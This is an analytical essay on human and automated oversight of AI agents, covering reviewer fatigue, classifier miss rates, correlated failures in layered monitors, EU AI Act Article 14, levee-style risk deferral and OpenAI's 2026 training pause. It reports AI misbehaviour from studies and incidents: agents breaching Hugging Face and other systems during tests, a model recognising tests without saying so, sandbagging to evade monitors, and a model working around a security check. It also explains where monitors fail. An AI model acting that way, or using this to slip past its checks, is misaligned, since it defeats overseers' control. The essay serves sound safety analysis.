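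Even an attentive expert can struggle to check an agent's work. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe a biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. One agent had to calculate how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The team found the mistake only by examining how the agent had reached its answer.

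A researcher at the laboratory also described an error that can leave a graph looking normal. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can attach every label to the wrong video frame.

Reading the full record of what agents did is often impractical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

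A well-chosen summary can make checking much faster. One of the laboratory's researchers checked an analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall in turn, so a glance at the graph reveals many errors, though not a shift of one frame. The fieldwork covers one laboratory and did not measure attention, but it shows that a rested and motivated person can miss an error because it isn't visible in the output.

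### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Supervising agents may make people worse at supervising them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues this in four steps. The evidence is much stronger for the first two steps than for the last two.

| Step | Evidence about agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Agents produce more than a person can properly review | The developers' interviews and the 7,230-word log | Research on earlier automation |
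| Overloaded people approve with less thought | The developers' shortcuts and the testers' falling catch rate | Experiments on complacency |
| With less practice, people lose the skill they need to judge the work | Developers say they understand the agent's code less well, but nobody measured their skill over time | The colonoscopy study and a brain-activity study of people who wrote essays with AI |
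| Companies train agents on these careless approvals, so agents learn to produce work that is easy to approve | No direct evidence | People's preference for chatbots that flatter them |

The last step would make the problem self-reinforcing. Suppose a tired user approves any plan with a confident summary, and the developer treats each approval as a sign of success. Training could then favour confident summaries over accurate ones, making mistakes harder for the next user to spot. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility. A developer could weaken it by checking approvals against an independent measure of whether the work was correct.

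The step about skill is also uncertain. To test it, researchers would have to measure how well the same people catch agents' errors before and after months of using agents, and compare them with people who had not used agents. The colonoscopy study comes closest, but it concerns a different task. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt the agent more often than new users do, which suggests that involvement doesn't simply decline with experience, although interruptions often have little to do with danger.

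Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to follow as they happen. They add that agents' abilities are growing faster than people can adjust. These are good reasons to expect people to adapt more slowly, but they don't show that people will fail to adapt.

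They partly accept a second objection, that better tools will solve the problem. Clearer displays help, but people seldom study explanations closely, and a convincing one can make them trust a wrong answer more. They reject the idea that better-trained agents will soon make human oversight unnecessary, because nobody has yet shown that training can achieve this.

### Automated checks and fewer decisions

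A more direct response is to have software do the routine checks. Software does not get tired, and auto mode's catch rate stayed flat in the Claude Code trial.

Automation also changes how rare the remaining dangers are. In the example from the first section, an agent proposes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The control blocks 90 of the harmful actions and 999 harmless ones:

| What the person reviews | Actions to review | Harmful actions among them | Share that is harmful |
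|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with no control | 100,000 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Only what the control allows | 98,911 | 10 | About 1 in 9,900 |
| Only what the control blocks | 1,089 | 90 | About 1 in 12 |

Reviewing the allowed actions is even harder than before, because the dangers are about ten times rarer. Reviewing the blocked actions is much easier, because dangers there are about as common as the tools in Wolfe's one-in-ten condition. The reviewer can also let through useful work that the control blocked by mistake, but won't see the ten harmful actions that it missed.

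Paying less attention can also be sensible. It is complacent only when people check less than the risk justifies. Suppose a careful look at one action takes 50 cents' worth of a developer's time, and each harmful action costs $2,000. Without a control, the expected loss is $2 per action, so careful review can be worth the time. Among the actions that the control allows, the expected loss is only about 20 cents per action, so reviewing all of them would cost more than it could save. If each harmful action cost $50,000 instead, the expected loss per allowed action would be about $5, and review would be worthwhile again.

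People may also pay more attention if they face fewer, more important decisions. In Anthropic's figures, users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts, which fits this idea. A plan covers a whole task in terms that a user can relate to the goal, whereas a prompt may show one obscure command.

The difference does not prove that people are better at catching danger in plans than in permission prompts. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, and plans may contain more to disagree with. A fair test would put the same known danger in a plan for some users and in a permission prompt for others, then compare how many in each group noticed it.

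Reviewing plans also depends on the agent following them, which the interviewed developers often assumed it would. For example, a user may approve a plan to delete old branches, and the agent may then write a deletion pattern that also matches a branch a colleague is working on. Approving the plan therefore works best alongside a check on each action. Mitchell and colleagues suggest another compromise, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together.

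### Planted tests, breaks and accountability

Because real weapons are rare, airport X-ray software sometimes adds a picture of one to the image of a real bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. These tests measure performance and let screeners see weapons more often.

Laboratory evidence suggests that this can improve attention. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. People missed fewer when the search was interrupted by short bursts in which targets were common and they learned at once whether they were right. They kept reporting targets more readily after targets became rare again. But the bursts mainly made people more willing to report a target, so a method like this can also increase false alarms.

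Overseeing agents may require too many planted tests. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, adding about 19 tests per 1,000 prompts raises the share that look dangerous to 2%. Reaching 10% takes about 110 tests, and Wolfe's volunteers still missed 16% of targets at that rate. A company could instead use short training sessions with many dangerous commands, as in the 2007 experiments. The tests must also look realistic, or users will learn to recognise the tests instead of the dangers.

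Mitchell and colleagues recommend using missed tests as a signal that a person needs a break, a different task or more training. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge staff. People may then concentrate on passing the tests.

Mackworth found that people who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests avoided the usual decline. Periods of manual work can also counter complacency. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people who briefly took over a machine's task noticed more of the machine's failures afterwards. Developers could similarly write some code without an agent, though neither experiment shows how often they would need to do so to keep their skills.

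Evidence that accountability makes people oversee automation more carefully is mixed. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students using a flight simulator made fewer errors if they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An earlier study of professional pilots found no clear benefit from telling them they were accountable, although those who felt more responsible checked the automation more often. Accountability cannot help people who lack the information or time to find a mistake. Passi and Singh warn that accountability can leave users blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

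Adding a second person may not help either. In another experiment by Skitka's group, pairs made about as many automation-related errors as people working alone. Uber's second operator might still have helped, because one person could watch the road while the other used the tablet. Two people who click through the same prompts aren't dividing the work in this way, so they may miss the same dangers.

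### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
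- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties depend mainly on what the system is for, so they could apply to an agent that ranks job applicants but not to an ordinary coding agent, which does not become high-risk merely by acting on its own.

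The duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The National Law Review (2026) sets out the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Knowing about automation bias is probably not enough to prevent it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that training and instructions do not prevent it. In the experiment with pairs, training about the bias made people less likely to follow a wrong recommendation, but no better at noticing problems that the automation failed to report. Failing to notice these problems matters most when a classifier wrongly allows a dangerous action, because nothing prompts the user to look.

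Article 14 requires overseers to be able to understand the system and stop it, as well as awareness, but it does not explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors they catch. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, proposes that the rules should require overseers to demonstrate that they can override the system, and that overseers should regularly practise the work without AI. In Tempe, the operator had completed a three-week training programme and had the authority to take control at any moment. Uber also had a camera pointed at her, but it did not use the recordings to check whether she was watching the road.

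## When a control is trusted more than it deserves

False assurance is the belief that a control's miss rate is lower than it is. Even overseers who pay full attention can hold this belief, and it can occur without any change in how carefully people work or how much they delegate.

Suppose a company's agent acts without human approval, and each month 100 of its actions would each do $2,000 of harm if nothing stopped them. The company believes its classifier misses 2% of harmful actions, so it expects to lose $4,000 a month. The classifier really misses 8%, so the average loss is $16,000. Staff read every alert carefully and the agent does the same work as before, so neither complacency nor risk compensation is involved. But the company turns down a backup service that costs $5,000 a month and would halve its average loss, because it thinks the service would save only $2,000 a month when it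 would really save $8,000.

If all the damage were visible, the company would soon correct its mistake, because it would see about eight incidents a month instead of two. But leaked data or a subtle program fault can stay hidden for much longer.

People who underestimate a control's miss rate have a reason to delegate more and check less, so false assurance can also cause the other two problems.

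### Tests that differ from real use

A miss rate depends on which cases the tester chooses. Suppose a classifier misses 2% of easy cases, such as erasing a whole disk, and 70% of hard ones, such as deleting a colleague's branch. A test with only easy cases would give a miss rate of 2%. If one in ten harmful actions in real use is a hard case, the true rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 70% = 8.8%. The choice of cases helps explain why auto mode missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands in one study but 81% of unsafe actions on unclear requests in another.

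A detector can also depend too heavily on its training data. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained a detector to find false claims that two language models had both accepted. They scored it by how often it ranked a false claim above a true one, so guessing would score 50%. It scored 82% on the kind of data it was trained on, but detectors scored only 64% to 66% on new datasets, so about half the advantage over guessing disappeared.

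The agent may behave differently during a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a language model's internal activity into text. One model describes the activity in words, and another tries to reconstruct it from that description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model had internally identified a situation as a test without saying so.

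If an agent behaves better in tests than in real use, its control can seem more effective than it is. Suppose the agent proposes 10 harmful actions in a test and 100 in the same amount of real work, and the control misses 10% of them both times. One gets through in the test and ten in real use. A company that counts only the harmful actions that got through in the test, and assumes the agent proposed 100, will conclude that the control misses 1%.

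*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, reports that models trained on text describing monitors or test design learned to evade monitors and scored as safer on benchmarks. It also reports that replaying real conversations and simulating real deployments measured misbehaviour more accurately.

The software around a model can also greatly change the result. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets, during an internal security evaluation. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise computer infrastructure in this kind of evaluation, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A company that measured the rate with them and relied on it for a model running without them could underestimate the danger by a factor of 100.

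### Actions the control never sees

A control may judge every action it checks correctly and still miss harm that happens elsewhere. If it checks a share c of all harmful actions and misses a share m of those, its overall miss rate is:

**1 − c × (1 − m)**

If a classifier checks 90% of harmful actions and misses 2% of those it checks, 11.8% of all harmful actions go undetected. Halving the classifier's error rate to 1% would lower that figure only to 10.9%, while halving the share of actions it never checks would lower it to 6.9%. In the test of auto mode on unclear requests, more than a third of the unsafe actions never reached the classifier.

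Developers sometimes test a model without the safeguards that customers' versions have, so that they can measure its full hacking ability, and rely on a sandbox to contain it. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models could reach the internet because of a configuration error in an outside company's test environment.

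OpenAI had also switched off its usual safeguards in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach. It later ran its automated reviewer on records from the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, though OpenAI does not report what share. This suggests that the reviewer could have helped, but a control that works in a company's products provides no protection in a research environment where nobody has turned it on.

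Other monitors read the reasoning a model writes as it works, so they cannot catch a plan the model doesn't write down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The same monitor can therefore have a higher miss rate on a new model than it had in tests on an older one.

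### Layers that fail on the same cases

Companies often combine controls so that one can catch what another misses. This works less well than it seems if both find the same actions difficult. Suppose a company uses two classifiers, each with the miss rates from the earlier example, and either can block an action:

| | Share of harmful actions | Missed by each classifier | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
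| Easy cases | 90% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Hard cases | 10% | 70% | 49% |
| All cases | 100% | 8.8% | 4.9% |

Together, the two classifiers let through 4.9% of harmful actions. About 80% of the actions that the first classifier misses are hard ones, and the second misses 70% of those. Multiplying the average miss rate of 8.8% by itself gives only 0.77%, less than a sixth of the actual rate, because it assumes that the classifiers fail independently.

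Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved a general version of this result. They considered programs that different people write separately to the same specification. For each input, they defined its difficulty as the share of such programs that fail on it. If someone picks two of the programs at random, the chance that both fail on a random input is:

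**(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty**

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. In the example with two classifiers, it is about 4.2 percentage points, the gap between 4.94% and 0.77%. The programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, which means that every input that can come up is equally hard. A low failure rate does not make failures independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, programs fail on average 2 times in 10,000, and a majority vote decides the output. Five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but seventeen are needed with the spread of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed.

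The formula gives an average over many possible pairs of programs. A particular pair can overlap less, or not at all, so a company has to test its own pair to know how much the two overlap.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on one million random inputs.

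The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some students made the same subtle mistakes. For example, four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds numbers. Students at different universities also shared failures, so a common teacher can't explain them all.

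Most of the programs were more reliable than their programmers had estimated. People can therefore trust a combination too much even when they are too pessimistic about each part. Knight and Leveson concluded that using several versions may be less reliable than the independence assumption implies, not that it is useless. They also cautioned that their result came from one small program and might not extend to others.

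AI coding agents produced a similar result with the same specification. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) collected 48 working versions from five agent systems, a range of models and three programming languages. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, so changing the model or the language did not remove them.

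Controls for agents often rely on language models, which tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, especially if both are accurate overall. On one set of questions, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of those that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the models. Improving two checkers can therefore make each one miss fewer problems while making their remaining errors more alike.

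A larger panel adds less protection than its size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated how many independent judges a panel of nine language models was worth. A standard formula for this is:

**n/(1 + (n − 1) × r)**

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

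Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a checker from a different developer made little difference. They tested pairs drawn from 15 openly available models on true and false claims. When they judged the claims from the models' internal activity, using a model from another family reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A checker from another family may make different mistakes but also more mistakes overall.

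For two classifiers that each miss 8.8%, the same fall in correlation would reduce the share that both miss from about 3.7% to 2.9%. That is a useful improvement, but 2.9% is still nearly four times the 0.77% expected if their misses were independent.

How the layers are combined also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

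Majority votes can also weaken a control. A majority vote of three classifiers like those in the example would miss 7.9% of harmful actions, but a vote of five would miss 8.4%. With more classifiers the rate approaches 10%, because the majority misses nearly every hard case. Eckhardt and Lee showed that adding versions can increase failures when most of them fail on the same inputs. If any one of three classifiers can block an action, they miss only 3.4%, but they may block up to three times as many harmless actions as one would.

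A better remedy is to combine controls that work in different ways. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which extends Eckhardt and Lee's theory, shows that using different development methods makes simultaneous failures less likely. For agents, that could mean pairing a classifier with a sandbox. Suppose the sandbox also misses 8.8% of harmful actions overall, but only 2% of those that are hard for the classifier. Then only about 0.3% get past both, fewer than if the two controls failed independently.

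After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI recommended several overlapping, independent controls for each security goal. Controls from separate companies are still not independent if they all check the text of the same command.

The studies of language models used questions and claims rather than harmful actions, so they don't measure how often real controls miss the same things. The Claude Code trial comes closer to measuring this, because its testers did worst on the commands that auto mode also missed.

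### Alerts that nobody acts on

A monitor that only raises alerts depends on people to stop harmful runs. If it detects 90% of harmful runs and staff stop 60% of those, they stop 54% of all harmful runs. The other 46% continue, although the monitor missed only 10%.

On 27 June 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, the company's monitoring raised an alert about an evaluation, and the on-call staff judged that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

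The monitor would pass a test that checked only whether it raised an alert. Staff investigated the alert but misjudged its importance, so the case doesn't fit the pattern of inattentive overseers. They may have found it hard to tell a real warning from the suspicious activity expected in a test of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes the company acknowledging that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

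The monitoring also did not alert the researchers running the evaluation, and OpenAI learned of the breach only about a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Another alert on 19 July led to an investigation, and OpenAI then stopped the evaluation.

If an alert paused the run automatically, staff would need a reason to continue rather than a reason to stop. But false alarms would then interrupt useful work. If only one alert in 12 is real, as in the earlier example of blocked actions, 11 of every 12 pauses would delay harmless runs. That may be acceptable for an evaluation of hacking ability but not for an agent that formats documents.

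### Do published limits prevent false assurance?

Publishing a measured miss rate helps prevent false assurance, as long as people apply it to the right cases. Anthropic's published figures for auto mode let users plan for the harmful actions that will get through. In a small sample, auto mode missed 17% of overreaching actions. A user who gives vague instructions on a shared server but relies on the 11% miss rate for clearly dangerous commands has false assurance.

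When a company combines controls, it should measure how much gets past all of them together. A small test is sometimes enough. In 200 planted tests, the two classifiers in the example would both miss about ten, whereas independent classifiers with the same average miss rate would both miss one or two. The tests must include a realistic proportion of hard cases, because the two classifiers would almost never both miss an easy one.

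Companies can find some of the errors two models share without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The method misses shared errors when both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one. With a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, the method found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers. A company can therefore use this check to show that two layers share errors, but it can't use the check to rule shared errors out.

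Supporters can also reply that imperfect layers still reduce harm. In the example, the second classifier cuts the miss rate from 8.8% to 4.9%, which prevents 44% of the remaining harm. Although the programs that Ron and colleagues tested shared many failures, taking a majority vote among three of them reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. About two thirds of the possible groups of three had no failures.

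This justifies adding a second classifier, but not assuming that its errors are independent of the first's. A company that believes its two classifiers together miss 0.77% will think it can let the agent take about 11 times as many actions as with one classifier, for the same expected harm. The true limit is about 1.8 times. If the company allows 11 times as many, its expected harm will be about six times as high as before it added the second classifier.

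Some developers openly state the limits of their controls. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote for the company's interpretability team that these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The same month, the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that researchers poorly understand how well many monitoring techniques work and where they fail.

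Such warnings make it harder to accuse developers of hiding the problem. They can also discourage overconfidence, but a company cannot learn from a general warning whether a monitor misses 2% or 8%.

It is unclear whether caveats change what users do. Some users, such as the engineers at Nuro and Gusto, keep their riskiest work out of auto mode. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, but that finding concerns how well people notice errors. A caveat might have more effect on a single decision, such as whether to give an agent access to a live database.

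A warning's effect also depends on who has to act on it. Anthropic can act on Lindsey's warning by keeping other safeguards in place, whether or not its customers read it. Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand works only if each user knows about it and follows it. Developers could rely less on users by making agents ask by default before they change a production system.

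## Is the risk removed or only postponed?

A company can know a control's miss rate exactly and still overrate the control, because the harm it prevents this year may return later in a larger form. Sceptics sometimes say that runtime control only defers risk in this way. "Deferring risk" can mean four different things, three of which are objections to runtime control and one a defence of it.

### Four meanings of deferral

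Controls that check one action at a time can miss small errors that accumulate. Suppose an agent merges duplicate customer records, and one merge in 1,000 joins two different people. No single merge looks dangerous, so an action classifier allows them all. After 200,000 merges the company has about 200 wrong records, and it may discover them all at once, when it sends customers each other's bills. Audits answer much of this objection, since checking the first 3,000 merges would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

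A control can also replace frequent small harms with rare large ones. If a sandbox stops an agent's everyday accidents, its owner may let the agent handle far more valuable data. If the agent then escapes the sandbox even once, it can do more damage than all those accidents would have. This objection has the most evidence, because geographers and economists have studied the same trade-off in areas protected by flood levees since the 1940s.

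Developers may come to rely on a control that is inadequate for later models. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning, for example, is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, in tests of monitor evasion the model sometimes avoided detection by deliberately underperforming. This is an objection to long-term plans that depend on one control.

A developer may also delay the risk deliberately, by holding a model back or watching it closely while training a better-behaved successor or building stronger safeguards. The control then only has to work until the successor or safeguards are ready. This argument for delay fails if the developer doesn't use the time to do that work.

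### What happened behind the levees

From 1917, the US government treated floods mainly as an engineering problem and built a levee or dam if the expected benefits exceeded the cost. White (1945) objected in *Human Adjustment to Floods* that although floods are "acts of God", "flood losses are largely acts of man". In most places the floods had changed little, but people had moved into their path.

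Flood protection can draw more people onto the land it protects. White, a geographer, noted that it can lead farmers to grow different crops and city centres to expand, as in Ohio's Miami Valley after a flood in 1913. He counted this more intensive use as a benefit. It is one while the levee holds, but it also means more is lost when a flood is too big for the levee. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which builds many levees, credits White with showing that they can increase the damage when unsuspecting people develop the land behind them.

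White himself praised New Orleans for carrying on business behind a levee while the river stood high above the streets. In 2005, Hurricane Katrina's storm surge broke through other levees and floodwalls around New Orleans and flooded most of the city.

A hypothetical town floods once every five years on average and loses $2 million each time, or $400,000 a year. A new levee keeps out everything except a flood that comes once in 100 years and does $10 million of damage, so the average loss falls to $100,000 a year. If people then build until the property at risk is worth four times as much, the rare flood does $40 million of damage and the average returns to $400,000. But a town that could afford $2 million of repairs may never recover from a $40 million loss.

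People did build behind levees. In the 1950s, White led a follow-up study of American cities. It found that building on flood plains had continued even though the country had spent $4 billion on flood protection since 1936, according to Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*. This doesn't prove that levees caused the building, because growing cities might have spread onto the same land anyway.

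*A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) found that new levees raised the rate of housing development by more than 50% compared with areas without levees. The effect lasted for decades but weakened over time.

Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, combined records of thousands of American levee systems with about 70 years of land-use data. After a levee was built, urban growth accelerated more on the protected flood plain than in the surrounding county. They also found that this effect had reversed over time, and suggested regulation as the reason. If they are right, a safeguard need not increase exposure, as long as someone limits what people can put behind it.

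Fewer studies have measured whether people end up worse off. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes how Nicholas Pinter and colleagues modelled floods of different sizes in the Sny Island district on the Mississippi, with and without its levees. They accounted for possible levee failure.

The levees prevented about $51 million of damage a year, mainly to farming. But up to a third of the homes behind them faced a higher risk of flood damage than they would have without a levee, because a levee failure is so destructive. The levees also sent up to eight feet of extra water into Hannibal, Missouri. A control can therefore reduce total harm while increasing it for some of the people it is supposed to protect and for others who had no say in it.

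Pinter argues that new levees make sense where the property they protect is concentrated, valuable and already there. He thinks it was a mistake to build a levee around Natomas, a largely undeveloped flood plain near Sacramento, and then build billions of dollars of new infrastructure behind it.

By the same test, a classifier makes most sense for agents that people already run without checks. It makes less sense as the reason for giving agents work that a company would otherwise never have delegated, but that is the autonomy supporters of runtime control most want to allow.

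### Where agents differ from rivers

The levee comparison fits a sandbox better than a classifier, because a sandbox may stop nearly everything for years and then fail all at once. A classifier lets some harm through all the time. Auto mode missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands in the Claude Code trial, so its users have regular chances to see that it is imperfect, if they notice the damage.

A company can also withdraw an agent more easily than a town can move thousands of houses away from a river. An administrator can cancel the agent's access to a database in minutes. Withdrawing the agent becomes harder once the company's staff have forgotten how to do the work without it.

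In other ways agents are more worrying than rivers. Engineers have decades of flood records, and a river changes little from one year to the next. Developers replace their models every few months, and each new model can do things that nobody tested the old controls against. Agents can also look for ways around their controls, which rivers don't do. The long-running model that OpenAI paused in 2026 worked around a security check.

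Thousands of companies may use the same model behind the same classifier. If an attacker finds a command that the classifier always allows, all of them are exposed at once.

### A model with two periods

A simple model separates the risk that a control removes from the risk that returns. Suppose the future has two periods, and a disaster in either one would be so severe that nobody gets a second chance. R₁ is the chance of a disaster in the first period. R₂ is the chance of one in the second period, if the first passes safely. The total risk is:

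**T = R₁ + (1 − R₁) × R₂**

The figures below are illustrative, because nobody has measured either risk. Without control, R₁ is 4% and R₂ is 10%, so T = 4% + 0.96 × 10% = 13.6%. A control then cuts R₁ to 1%.

| | R₁ | R₂ | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 4% | 10% | 13.6% |
| Control, and nothing else changes | 1% | 10% | 10.9% |
| Control, and reliance on it raises the later risk | 1% | 15% | 15.9% |
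| Control, and developers use the time well | 1% | 6% | 6.9% |

The control lowers R₁ by 3 percentage points but lowers the total risk by only 2.7, because anyone who avoids the early disaster still faces the risk in the second period. By itself, the control postpones only the other 0.3 points. The 2.7-point gain disappears only if people's reliance on the control raises R₂ from 10% to at least (13.6% − 1%)/0.99, or about 12.7%, which would make the second period more than a quarter more dangerous.

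This margin depends heavily on how dangerous the second period already is. If R₂ starts at 40% instead of 10%, the same control lowers the total from 42.4% to 40.6%, and that reduction disappears if R₂ rises above about 41.8%. People who expect later models to be very dangerous therefore have good reason to worry about even slight dependence.

Several things could raise R₂. Companies may give agents access that is hard to take back, just as a town built behind a levee is hard to move. Staff may lose the skills to do the agents' work or check it. Developers may spend less on training well-behaved models because runtime control catches most of the bad behaviour. A more capable model may then get past the control.

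R₂ could fall if developers study the actions the control blocked and correct the training that led to them. Time also helps if outside testers use it to examine the models, or if governments use it to prepare for a serious incident.

Small disasters can lower R₂ too, because they serve as warnings. The Hugging Face breach, for example, added urgency to OpenAI's work on security. OpenAI believes the safeguards then in its products would have prevented the breach. If OpenAI had switched them on for the evaluation, R₁ would have been lower, but the company might have fixed less afterwards. A company can still learn from the attempts it blocks by investigating each serious one as if it had succeeded.

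### How OpenAI used its slowdown in August 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI later concluded that Astra had crossed the "critical" threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

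OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, described a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on the tasks it attempts. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

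OpenAI spent much of the time on control. It isolated risky work from the internet, strengthened its sandboxes and extended its monitoring, which had not covered all training and testing with tools. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

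The company also changed how staff must respond to alerts. In June, on-call staff received a warning and let the evaluation continue. Under the new rules, if a likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers an alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so a harmful run might still continue for about an hour after detection.

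OpenAI also applied its alignment techniques (training meant to make a model act as people intend) at more stages of reinforcement learning, and required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that a model must now pass an alignment evaluation before the company uses it internally.

On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported large improvements in behaviour. In tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving its task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also never tried to get around OpenAI's automated reviewer after it blocked an action.

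These results do not show that a two-week pause made the model safer. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed the earliest stage of training. OpenAI also based the test of forbidden targets on the Hugging Face breach, a failure it had just studied closely, so Astra's perfect score is weaker evidence of how it would respond to unfamiliar temptations.

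Even so, OpenAI writes that its monitoring safeguards "cannot replace good alignment", and that it wants future models to behave so well that they never trigger these safeguards. Astra behaved better than its predecessor in these tests, but its reasoning was harder to monitor, which made the need for both alignment and control clearer.

Anthropic, by contrast, said in the same week that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This position comes closer to substituting control for delay, although Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that had led OpenAI to pause.

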